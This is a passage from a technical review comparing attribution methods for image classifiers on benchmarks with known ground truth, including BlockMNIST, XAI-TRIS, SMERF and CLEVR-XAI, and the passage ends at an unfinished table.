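Shah and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion on the same networks. After standard training on BlockMNIST, all five methods marked both blocks. When the digit was always on top (BlockMNIST-Top), or after adversarial training, they marked only the digit, except for LRP on the ResNet18. LRP still marked the square in both cases, and for some BlockMNIST images it marked only the square. Feature leakage cannot explain why LRP marked the square in BlockMNIST-Top, because no digit ever appeared in the bottom block. This result may not hold for other LRP rules.

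The occlusion result is harder to interpret. If occlusion marks the square, covering parts of the square must have changed the class score, so the scores depended at least partly on it. This is consistent with the check that blanked the null block, which measured only predicted classes. Covering part of the square also creates a new shape, which may look more like a digit than the whole square does. The marks that occlusion puts on the null block may therefore accurately show what the network did.

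*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) reports a replication with Integrated Gradients and a different leakage score. The score is the square root of the sum of squared attributions in the null block, averaged over images. The table also shows each network's accuracy when an attacker can slightly change every pixel.

| Training | Leakage score | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
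|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, one-step attacks (FGSM) | 3.324 | 99.02% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, repeated small steps (PGD) | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |
| Standard, with a penalty on large input gradients | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| Standard, with the penalty proposed in the paper | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |

Adversarial training with PGD, which Shah and colleagues used, lowered the score by 37%, while the one-step version lowered it by only 9%. The gradient penalty made the network fairly robust to attacks but barely reduced leakage, so robustness alone does not prevent it. The paper also tested whether sharp bends in the network's output cause leakage. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function hardly changed the score (3.533), and penalising second derivatives raised it (4.258).

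The leakage score is not divided by the attribution in the digit's block, so a network whose class scores are smaller overall would get a lower leakage score even if its maps looked the same. The table therefore can't show how much of the attribution moved from the square to the digit.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses BlockMNIST to test a method for repairing networks. The method edits the weights of selected layers so that an image with an unwanted feature produces the same activations as a cleaned copy. With one cleaned image, the leakage score fell from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%.

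Yang and colleagues see leakage as a fault in the network, which they think relies on the square when it classifies. Shah and colleagues instead fault the practice of reading the gradient as a map of what mattered. The check with the blanked null block supports Shah and colleagues, since a network that relied on the square should have changed many of its predictions. It doesn't settle the matter, because a smaller reliance could change only the scores. Blanking the square and recording the change in the class score would be a better test than a leakage score, which is consistent with either interpretation.

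### Why adversarial training changes the maps

An attacker who may change every pixel by up to a small amount ε can change the class score by about

ε × Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A network therefore resists such attacks if its score is high compared with the sum of its absolute derivatives. The ten-input example from the previous section shows how this discourages leakage. If both networks are scaled to output 1 when the signal is 1, the summing network has a derivative of 1 for each of the five possible positions, for a total of 5. The network with thresholds has a derivative of 1.5 for the position with the signal and 0 elsewhere, for a total of 1.5. The summing network is easier to attack because small changes to the empty positions also affect its output.

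Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They analysed a training objective that coincides with adversarial training for one common loss function and resembles it for others. As the number of training examples and hidden units goes to infinity and the attacks weaken at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible. Among all such classifiers, it minimises a combination of the average sum of absolute derivatives and a measure of the size of the weights. Penalties on a sum of absolute values tend to push many of the values to zero, which would explain why the maps of adversarially trained networks have few bright pixels. The theorem does not guarantee that those pixels are on the object.

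Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, address which pixels remain. They start from the observation that realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, a part they call the data manifold. Some small changes turn an image into another realistic one, while others, such as random speckle, take it off the manifold. The gradient splits into two corresponding parts, and a penalty on its squared length becomes

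λ‖∇S‖² = λ‖∇S along the manifold‖² + λ‖∇S off the manifold‖²

The network needs the part along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part lowers accuracy. Robust training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first, since shrinking it does not lower accuracy on realistic images.

Srinivas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, fit this argument. As they gave robustness more weight in training, the networks first became less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while their sensitivity along the manifold barely changed. With still more weight, sensitivity along the manifold dropped too, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients looked most like realistic image structure at intermediate levels, so more adversarial training does not always give better maps.

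In a test inspired by BlockMNIST, the letter "A" was added to MNIST images as a distractor, and noise was put on either the digit or the letter. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to it. This suggests that the two networks differ in degree, whereas the maps of Shah and colleagues suggest a sharper difference.

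Srinivas and colleagues also state a theorem that the gradient of the optimal classifier is zero on any distractor, which they define as a part of the image independent of the label. This cannot hold for every distractor, since the optimal classifier in the previous section has a non-zero derivative for the suppressor x₂. The theorem is more plausible for BlockMNIST, because the square never varies and so cannot help cancel noise in the digit. The claim that adversarially trained networks resemble the optimal classifier rests on experiments, as they acknowledge.

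### Whether a robust network's map describes the standard network

The clean map from an adversarially trained network may not explain a standard network, even though both classify BlockMNIST almost perfectly. Networks with the same predictions can work differently, as the two ten-input networks do. A map that shows no sensitivity at the empty positions is correct only for the network with thresholds, because the summing network is sensitive there.

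On harder datasets, standard and adversarially trained networks differ even in their predictions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared them on three datasets. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, so the two networks must have disagreed on at least a quarter of the images.

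The adversarially trained networks had more concentrated gradient maps, but the size of the increase varied by dataset. On a scale where 0 means attribution is spread evenly and values near 1 mean a few pixels have almost all of it, concentration rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues also found that their maps were less stable, as measured by how much a map changed for a given change in the network's output.

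A map from an adversarially trained network is therefore evidence about that network. The map is useful if people will use that network, but it does not explain an existing standard network.

### DiET, which tunes the network to ignore the background

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, also alter the network but try to keep its predictions the same. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), looks for the smallest set of pixels that is enough to reproduce the network's output. It produces a binary mask for each image, in which 1 marks pixels to keep and 0 marks pixels to replace with a uniform colour close to the dataset's average.

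A standard network may react to the uniform colour itself, because it has never seen such images. DiET therefore trains the masks and the network in turns. It starts with a copy of the original network and masks that keep everything, and then repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the masks to keep as few pixels as possible while the copy gives similar outputs for the masked and the full image.
2. Round the masks to 0 and 1, keeping fewer pixels in each round.
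3. Adjust the copy so that its outputs for masked and full images match, and so that its outputs for full images match those of the original network.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on a dataset they call Hard MNIST. Each image has a large digit at a random position on a coloured background, along with smaller distractor digits and patches of noise. The ground-truth mask is the large digit. They also used chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia" and added a barely visible patch of noise to every normal one. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. This is much stronger evidence that the network used the patch than high accuracy alone would be.

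For each image, they marked as many pixels as the ground-truth mask contains and computed the IoU.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

FullGrad combines the input gradient with gradients for the network's bias terms. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the centre of the X-rays and missed the patch completely.

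An IoU of 0.461 for two sets of equal size means about 63% of the marked pixels lie on the digit, compared with about 21% for the input gradient. DiET's masks are deliberately coarse, which probably reduces their overlap with thin strokes. B-cos networks, whose architecture aligns their weights with the input, did equally well on Hard MNIST, with an IoU of 0.465. But they have to be trained from scratch, and Bhalla and colleagues could not get one to train properly on the X-rays.

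The main objection to DiET is that it explains an altered network. Bhalla and colleagues respond that the tuned copy made the same prediction as the original for 99.6% of Hard MNIST images and for all of the X-rays. Adversarially trained networks usually agree with the original far less often. Still, matching predictions do not prove that the tuned copy and the original use the same pixels.

Bhalla and colleagues measured how strongly each network reacts to the background. They masked everything outside the ground-truth region and added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, a sum that can range from 0 to 2. On Hard MNIST, the average was 0.107 for the original network and 0.027 for the tuned copy, so the original reacted about four times as strongly. A DiET mask leaves this reaction out, but the reaction was small in absolute terms, so the mask may still be a good approximation.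 The masks also worked fairly well on the original network. Its predictions generally held up better when Bhalla and colleagues deleted the pixels that DiET ranked lowest than when they deleted the pixels that gradient-based methods ranked lowest.

In a further test, they trained networks to classify correctly while having gradients that pointed to an arbitrary area in the top left corner. On Hard MNIST, the IoU fell from 0.117 to 0.002 for the input gradient and from 0.295 to 0.040 for Grad-CAM, but barely changed for DiET, from 0.461 to 0.454. If these networks still classified by the digit, DiET's mask should have stayed almost the same.

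It is less clear what DiET would do with a network that used a larger region than it needed. The method searches for the smallest sufficient set of pixels and tunes the network to work with only those pixels, so it could mark the smallest clue in the dataset instead of the one the original network used. The X-rays don't show which clue it would mark, because the patch was both the clue the network used and a very small region that revealed the label.

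## Images with pixels that only cancel noise, and whether such pixels are important

Wilming and colleagues built images in which some background pixels, called suppressors, help a network cancel noise, unlike the square in a BlockMNIST image, which never varies and so cannot help cancel noise in the digit. They count any importance that a map gives to suppressor pixels as an error. That choice is open to dispute, because the classifier does respond to these pixels.

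### The linear benchmark

Each image has 8 × 8 pixels and is a weighted sum of three components:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

The label y is 1 or −1. The signal pattern a has two blobs of opposite sign, in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right corners, and its strength ρ is drawn at random for each image. The last component, η, is noise correlated between pixels. All three components have the same overall size before weighting, and the weights add up to 1.

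The upper left corner contains both signal and distractor, while the upper right contains only the distractor. A classifier can estimate the strength of the distractor from the upper right and subtract it from the upper left, just as the model x₁ − 2x₂ subtracted the heartbeat. The ground-truth mask consists of the pixels where a is nonzero, which are exactly the pixels that depend statistically on the label.

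Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths (λ₁), from 0 to 0.08. They trained linear classifiers, the best possible kind for these data. Accuracy rose from chance at λ₁ = 0 to almost 100% at λ₁ = 0.08.

With no signal in the images, every attribution method scored at chance. At the highest signal strength, activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect AUROC. (PatternNet estimates an activation pattern for each unit of a network and passes the patterns backwards in place of the weights.) LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median of about 0.6, not far above chance. LRP and a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between pixels did moderately well.

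LIME and LRP gave the upper right corner about as much importance as the upper left. LRP and permutation importance ranked the upper right above the lower left, where the signal appears without the distractor. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left, classifiers had to rely more on the suppressors, and the precision of the affected methods fell considerably.

On single images, the plain gradient ranked just below PatternNet and PatternAttribution and above LRP. This is probably because a linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, while the simplest LRP rule multiplies it by the pixel values and so adds each image's noise to the map.

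The pattern methods score almost perfectly, but they compute nearly the same quantity that defines the mask. Activation patterns measure how each pixel covaries with the classifier's output, and the output of an accurate classifier closely follows the label. Wilming and colleagues point out that the covariance between pixels and labels, which requires no classifier, would also earn an optimal score. A high score therefore shows that a method finds pixels related to the label, but not that it describes a particular classifier.

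Activation patterns do contain some information about the classifier. If the inputs are x₁ = s + 2r and x₂ = r, a model that computes x₁ − x₂ outputs s + r, which removes only half the noise. This output covaries with x₂, so the activation pattern is nonzero at x₂ and shows the noise that the model left in its output. But PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and the map barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suspect that statistics of the training data dominate such maps.

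### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the benchmark to problems that a linear classifier cannot solve. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. One shape looks like a T and the other like an L. There are four classification problems:

- LIN: images of one class have a T near the top left, and images of the other have an L near the bottom right. The mask covers both places in every image, because a missing T is as informative as an L.
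- MULT: the shapes and places are the same, but each shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it. On a background of random noise, this changes how much the pixels vary without changing their average, so a linear classifier fails.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, and each shape either brightens or darkens the background. In one class the two shapes do the same, and in the other they do the opposite.
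- RIGID: every image contains a single, smaller T or L at a random position, rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees. The mask covers only that shape.

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel is independent; smoothed noise, in which nearby pixels have similar values; and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors because the pixels next to a shape reveal the noise underneath it.

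Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination and trained an MLP, a convolutional network (CNN) and, for LIN, also a linear classifier. They adjusted the weight α of the shapes relative to the background until the average accuracy was at least 80%. The table gives this weight, followed by the accuracy of the MLP and the CNN.

| Problem | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
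|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | 0.03 (87.9%, 90.1%) | 0.02 (100.0%, 99.9%) | 0.10 (86.2%, 93.9%) |
| MULT | 0.64 (85.8%, 100.0%) | 0.04 (89.2%, 98.5%) | 0.30 (91.2%, 91.3%) |
| XOR | 0.10 (99.9%, 100.0%) | 0.10 (100.0%, 100.0%) | 0.20 (99.9%, 100.0%) |
| RIGID | 0.575 (88.9%, 100.0%) | 0.375 (99.5%, 100.0%) | 0.60 (92.0%, 99.9%) |

In LIN, the networks were more accurate on smoothed noise than on white noise even though the shapes were fainter. This is probably because the networks used neighbouring pixels to subtract the noise, which would mean that they relied on suppressors.

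Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on correctly classified images. For comparison, they added four maps that don't depend on the network: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers, and the image itself. They scored each map by the share of attribution inside the mask and by the earth mover's distance, which measures how much attribution would have to move, and how far, to turn the map into the mask. A map that marks pixels just outside the shape scores better on this distance than one that marks pixels in a far corner.

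No method was best in every case, and the results depended heavily on the problem and the network. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, especially in RIGID. Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors, but the shapes in RIGID were also fainter on smoothed noise, with a weight of 0.375 instead of 0.575. Only XOR had the same weight on both backgrounds.

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) kept the weight of the shapes in XOR images at 0.2 while gradually replacing the white noise with smoothed noise. All methods got worse except PatternLocal, their own correction for suppressors. This cleaner comparison is better evidence that correlated backgrounds make attribution methods perform worse.

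PatternNet and PatternAttribution lost much of their advantage outside the linear problem. They did best in XOR, where both shapes are in the same place in every image, and worse in RIGID, where the shape's position varies between images. The XOR results cover only the MLP, because the CNNs did not train reliably in the software the two methods required. Clark and colleagues observe that both methods tend to reproduce the complete pattern for both classes. That works when the pattern is the same in every image, but an average over the dataset cannot locate a shape whose position varies.

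The Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in RIGID and XOR on smoothed noise. It detects edges without using the network, so its success comes from the images. Clark and colleagues smoothed the background over about ten pixels but the shapes over only 1.5, so almost the only edges left were the outlines of the shapes. They warn that the shapes in RIGID are unusually conspicuous. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the same filters failed on brain scans with soft-edged lesions. Some of the same researchers later used watermarks on photographs to study whether attribution methods favour conspicuous features in general.

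Clark and colleagues also worry that maps for the MLP and the CNN can differ greatly even when both networks classify well, but this may accurately reflect differences in how the networks work. In RIGID, an MLP might add up evidence from every position where a shape can appear, like the summing network in the ten-input example, while a CNN's filters respond to the shape wherever it is. Gradients for the MLP would then correctly show sensitivity at empty positions. XAI-TRIS can't settle this because its masks come from how the images were made, and nobody checked which pixels each network used.

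### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues' requirement that a method mark only features associated with the label is now called the statistical association property (SAP). It applies to each feature separately, and a method that left every map blank would satisfy it.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that the usual purposes of attribution maps all presuppose the SAP. If a map marks tissue unrelated to cancer, a radiologist may reject a sound model. A hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex either as a sign of job performance or to remove the effect of sex from another measurement. A non-zero score does not distinguish these uses, although a regulator would judge them very differently.

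The paper also questions whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In one example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where the label Y is 1 or −1 and X₂ is independent of it. The best model adds the two inputs and recovers Y exactly. Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2 and the output is 1. If X₂ rises to 5 in the real world, X₁ falls to −4 and the output is still 1. But if someone edits the recorded value of X₂ to 5 and leaves X₁ at −2, the output rises to 3.

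Turning up a lamp in a photographed scene may leave a classifier's output unchanged, even though brightening one background pixel in the image file would change it. Gradients, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all measure the effect of editing the file.

For some purposes, the effect of the edit matters. If the instrument that records X₂ breaks and always reports 0, the model in the example outputs −2 and predicts the wrong class. A map that left X₂ blank would hide this weakness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* accepts that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses, and Wilming and colleagues accept that influence on the output can be useful for debugging. They still consider influence insufficient without knowledge of the data, because the same weights can combine independent evidence in one dataset and cancel noise in another.

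No attribution map can satisfy both the SAP and sensitivity, one of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for Integrated Gradients. Under sensitivity, if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. With a baseline of (−2, 3) and an input of (−2, 5), the outputs are 1 and 3, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for X₂ while the SAP forbids one. The input (−2, 5) never occurs in the data, since Y would have to be 3, and a defender of the SAP could object to the example for that reason. But the conflict remains when the noise in the two inputs is Gaussian and only partly correlated, because any combination of values can then occur.

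The SAP also conflicts with part of XAI-TRIS. In XOR images, each pixel on the T or the L is equally likely to be bright or dark in either class, so on its own it is independent of the label. A method that satisfied the SAP would therefore have to leave the whole map blank, but the mask contains both shapes. The XOR mask fits only Clark and colleagues' broader wording, which also admits features tied to the label by the way the data were constructed. It does not agree with the single-pixel definition from the linear benchmark, although Clark and colleagues state that it does.

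RIGID has a similar problem, because most pixels have nearly the same distribution in both classes when the shape can be anywhere. Wilming and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that the information in such images may lie in the relationships between pixels. A strict single-pixel test suits problems in which each informative pixel is informative by itself, and much of ordinary image recognition is not like this.

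### Five definitions of an unimportant pixel

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish five main definitions of an unimportant feature rather than looking for one correct definition of importance. The table applies these definitions to a suppressor, to one of two random pixels whose match or mismatch determines the label, and to an exact copy of an informative pixel. It assumes an accurate network that uses the suppressor.

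| Definition | A pixel is unimportant if | Suppressor | One of two matching pixels | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | on its own, it is independent of the label | Unimportant | Unimportant | Important |
| Conditional | it adds no information about the label once all other pixels are known | Important | Important | Unimportant |
| Risk-based | the best model of a chosen type does equally well without it | Important | Important, if the model type can represent the rule | Unimportant |
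| Functional | changing it does not change the network's output | Important | Important | Depends on the network |
| Causal | changing it in the world does not change the label | Unimportant | Important | Unimportant |

The SAP uses the marginal definition. The conditional definition handles the matching pixels correctly, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly identical, so almost any single pixel adds very little once the rest are known. The causal definition can be stricter still when the label records what was in front of the camera. Even the pixels on a dog are then unimportant, because editing them does not change the animal.

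A method respects a definition of importance if it gives a score of zero to every feature that is unimportant under that definition. Raskutti and colleagues show that the input gradient and Integrated Gradients respect the functional definition. Correlation with the label respects the marginal definition. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which compares the error of the best model with and without a feature, respects the risk-based definition.

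The reverse often fails, so a score of zero does not prove that a feature is unimportant. Correlation misses nonlinear relationships. Integrated Gradients gives zero if the output rises along the path from the baseline and then falls by the same amount. Raskutti and colleagues also compared maps for ten handwritten zeros from MNIST. For the digits the network classified most confidently, the gradient maps were almost blank because the output had saturated, while Integrated Gradients still marked pixels.

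Shapley values are harder to classify, because they can divide up different quantities. Raskutti and colleagues consider a version that divides up the reduction in a model's error. In their example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the label. X₁ adds no information once X₃ is known, so it is unimportant under the risk-based definition. Its Shapley value is still positive, because it averages X₁'s contribution over combinations of features, including some without X₃ to which X₁ adds information.

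They also ran the methods on ten kinds of artificial data. For most of them, they used the true formula instead of a trained model. In one dataset, the features came in nearly identical pairs, and the formula used both features in each pair. Integrated Gradients and permutation importance gave high scores to both. LOCO gave hardly any importance to either, because removing one barely increased the error. Both results follow from how the methods define importance.

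Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if they target the same kind of importance. By that standard, the linear benchmark fairly tests whether a method finds pixels associated with the label, but it is not a fair way to compare how well activation patterns and gradients describe the classifier.

### Corrections for suppressors

One way to map label-related pixels, suggested by Wilming and colleagues, is to keep only the pixels marked by both a conventional method and a statistical test of association. This would remove suppressors, but also every pixel of the shapes in XOR.

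MinShap, one of the methods that Raskutti and colleagues tested, replaces the average in the Shapley value with a minimum. A feature's score is the smallest contribution it makes to any combination of other features. When contributions are measured as reductions in error, a suppressor scores zero because it contributes nothing on its own, and so does any other feature that is useful only together with others. In the artificial datasets where the label depended on products of features or on whether their signs matched, MinShap gave every feature a score of zero.

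PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, tries to remove suppressors without losing such combinations. It adapts the activation pattern to a single image:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the image, for instance with LIME. Its weights w may include suppressors.
2. Apply the linear model to real training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image.
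3. Score each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output across these images, divided by the variance of the output plus a small constant for stability.

The second step uses the linear model's output instead of the true labels. Gjølbye and colleagues explain that an explanation based on the labels would describe the task rather than the network.

An example with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, illustrates the method. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and d is noise, so x₃ is a suppressor. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) removes the noise and equals s₁s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), and the suppressor gets the largest score.

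With these weights, the covariance between x₃ and the linear model's output is the variance of d times (−1 − 2 + 3), which is 0. PatternLocal's scores for the three inputs are proportional to (−1, 2, 0). The suppressor, x₃, therefore gets a score of 0, but x₁ and x₂ get nonzero scores even though neither is associated with the label on its own.

The result is exact only when the neighbourhood is wide, because the calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the closeness weights make the inputs look almost uncorrelated, and the scores are again proportional to the gradient. Users therefore face a trade-off between removing suppressors and describing the network's behaviour near one image.

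On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in XOR and RIGID with an MLP, but in RIGID on smoothed noise, the edge filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to bring its maps close to the ground-truth masks of a separate set of images. Someone explaining a real network would not have such masks. The tuning also favours PatternLocal somewhat, because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and the plain gradient had none.

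The results on brain scans were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues used a CNN to classify artificial lesions in MRI slices as compact or irregular, with three to five lesions per slice. For PatternLocal and LIME, they first grouped the pixels into small regions. They evaluated the maps using a distance, where lower is better, once in full and once with only the scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

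| Method | Distance, full map | Share inside lesions, full map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share inside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1% | 0.102 | 17.3% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9% | 0.196 | 2.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% | 0.166 | 46.2% |
| Input gradient | 0.124 | 6.7% | 0.171 | 19.6% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4% | 0.185 | 0.0% |

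On the full maps, PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients, the input gradient and even the edge filter. When a high threshold kept only the top scores, PatternLocal had the lowest distance, but Integrated Gradients still placed a much larger share of its attribution inside the lesions. The share for Integrated Gradients had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across images. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the high threshold more realistic, since people tend to look only at the most prominent regions. At that threshold, about five sixths of PatternLocal's attribution fell outside the lesions, partly because the regions it highlighted did not follow the lesions' outlines.

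PatternLocal also needs training images that show the same things in roughly the same places as the image it explains. Brain scans usually meet this condition because hospitals take them from standard angles. Gjølbye and colleagues think the method may break down on ordinary photographs, where the same region can show a dog in one image and the sky in another.

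## Drawn scenes in which the classification rule is known

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces SMERF, a benchmark that includes a check on which pixels the network uses, which Clark and colleagues did not do for XAI-TRIS. Kim and colleagues draw a few simple objects, train a network to label the drawings by a fixed rule, and then compare its predictions on images that differ in one object to see whether they follow the rule. Their motivating example is a classifier that detects baseball bats. Most people would expect its attribution map to highlight the bat, but that map would be wrong if the network inferred the bat from the player and the glove.

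### A letter and two boxes

Each SMERF image has 64 × 64 pixels and a black background. It can contain up to three white objects at random positions: a letter, a large box (10 × 10 pixels) and a small box (4 × 4 pixels). The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each of seven rules.

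| Rule | Combinations with a label | Lowest accuracy on any combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 12 | 100% |
| 0 for an A, 1 for a B | 8 | 100% |
| 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 12 | 96.8% |
| With the small box: 1 if the large box is there too, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for an A, 1 for a B | 10 | 95.0% |
| With the large box: 1 if the small box is there too, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for an A, 1 for a B | 10 | 91.3% |
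| With the small box: 0 for an A, 1 for a B. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 | 90.0% |
| With the large box: 0 for an A, 1 for a B. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 | 92.3% |

Kim and colleagues call the first two rules simple because a single object determines the label. They call the other five complex. They left out combinations in which the rule needs a letter and the image has none, because the image would have no label.

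The accuracy on each combination shows which objects the network uses. If two combinations differ only in the letter, and the network gives the same label to nearly all images in both, the letter rarely changes its decision. The network can't use one object as a stand-in for another, because the objects appear in all combinations. This check covers only predictions, so an irrelevant object may still shift the class score a little.

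### "1 if both boxes are present"

Suppose the rule is "1 if both boxes are present", and an image contains both boxes and the letter A. Removing the A or changing it to a B should leave the prediction at 1, while removing either box should change it to 0. The ground-truth mask therefore covers only the two boxes, and a correct attribution map does not highlight the letter.

The trained network followed this rule closely but not perfectly. It correctly classified all 500 test images with both boxes and no letter, but it made 16 errors when there was also an A and 12 when there was a B. The letter therefore slightly affects this network's classifications, so faint attribution to the letter would not be a mistake.

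Kim and colleagues score maps by IoU and by the share of attribution inside the mask, and treat 0.5 as the threshold for both. The two boxes cover 116 of the 4,096 pixels, so a uniform map would have a share of 0.03. To compute IoU, they blur the map and select as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains. The 0.5 threshold for IoU is lenient here, since a map that covers all of the large box and none of the small one would still reach 0.76.

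IoU also ignores weaker attribution to other objects. In an example from Kim and colleagues, every pixel of the correct object scores 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8. The IoU is a perfect 1, although the irrelevant object has 24% of the attribution.

### How the ten methods did

The benchmark covers the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM and four other methods. Deconvnet resembles Guided Backpropagation but ignores which ReLUs were active. Deep Taylor Decomposition is closely related to LRP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline image, and DeepSHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values.

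Under the simple rules, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation put less than half of their attribution on the correct object, while the other six methods averaged more than half. Under the complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached half, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. All ten methods had an average IoU below 0.5 under the complex rules.

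The black background probably explains part of this ranking, because a plain gradient can mark black pixels, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline cannot. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method did worse. Even under the simple rules, each method then fell far short of the threshold on its worst combination of objects.

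Extra objects also lowered the scores when the rule stayed the same. When the rule depended only on the large box, every method put a smaller share of its attribution on the box if a letter was present. Some decline is almost inevitable, because a method that scores black pixels 0 puts all its attribution on the box when the box is alone. But the letter should have received almost no attribution.

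For the complex rules, Kim and colleagues used larger networks and more training images, which could have affected the comparison. But the scores also dropped with AlexNet and VGG16, so the choice of network is unlikely to be the main cause. Adversarial training improved the scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad under the simple rules, but all methods still scored worse under the complex ones.

In a conference talk, Kim and colleagues showed attribution maps for four networks and asked whether any of the networks relied only on the letter. Two did, one used the large box, and one used both boxes. A user would struggle to work this out from the maps, because even Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object regardless of the rule.

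Some failures under the conditional rules depend on how one defines importance. Under the fifth rule in the table, an image with the large box and a B but no small box has the label 0. Removing the B would not change the label, so the mask contains only the large box. Most methods marked the B more strongly than the box, and 13 of the 15 variants tested had their lowest share on this combination.

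The exact Shapley values would not match the mask either. Suppose the network outputs 0 for an empty image. Adding the B first raises the output to 1, but adding it after the large box leaves the output at 0, so the B's Shapley value is 1/2. The large box gets −1/2, because it changes nothing when added first and lowers the output from 1 to 0 when added second. The B contributes relative to an empty image, even though the network would make the same prediction without it. An empty baseline is also awkward here, because the rule gives empty images no label and the training data did not include any.

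This objection doesn't apply to the "both boxes" rule, because the Shapley values there (1/2 for each box and 0 for the letter) agree with the mask.

### Questions about rendered scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) use a question to determine which objects matter. Their images show 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders of various colours, sizes and materials on a grey surface. A network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and picks one of 28 answers. The same image therefore has a different mask for each question, and a method that only highlights conspicuous objects will do badly.

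The benchmark has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones. A small program generates each question and its answer by filtering the scene's objects step by step, and the masks come from the objects it selects along the way. Arras and colleagues tested a Relation Network, which compares pairs of places in the image. It correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones. The table shows the average share of attribution inside each of four masks.

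| Method | Simple questions: target object | Simple questions: all objects | Complex questions: narrowest mask | Complex questions: broadest question-specific mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
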